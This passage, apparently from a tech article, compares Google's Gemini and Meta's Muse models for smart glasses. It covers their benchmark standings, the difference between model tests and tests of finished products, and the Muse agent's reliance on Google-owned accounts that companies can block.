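Tests of the models alone still favour Google. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon was far ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 on Artificial Analysis's index. That index emphasises long tasks, so the gap matters more for the Muse agent than for questions about buildings. In April, the two companies were almost level on tests with images.

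These scores cannot show which glasses answer better, because the model is only one part of the product. VisionClaw already runs Gemini on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, so researchers could compare Gemini and Meta AI on the same pair. Someone deciding which glasses to buy would instead need a test of the finished products, since a better camera might make up for a weaker model.

An agent's access to the wearer's accounts may matter as much as its model. Vegvari reports that the Muse agent can connect to Gmail and Google Calendar. Google, a competitor, owns both, so Meta relies on it for some of the information its agent needs most. Companies can shut the agent out, as Amazon already has.
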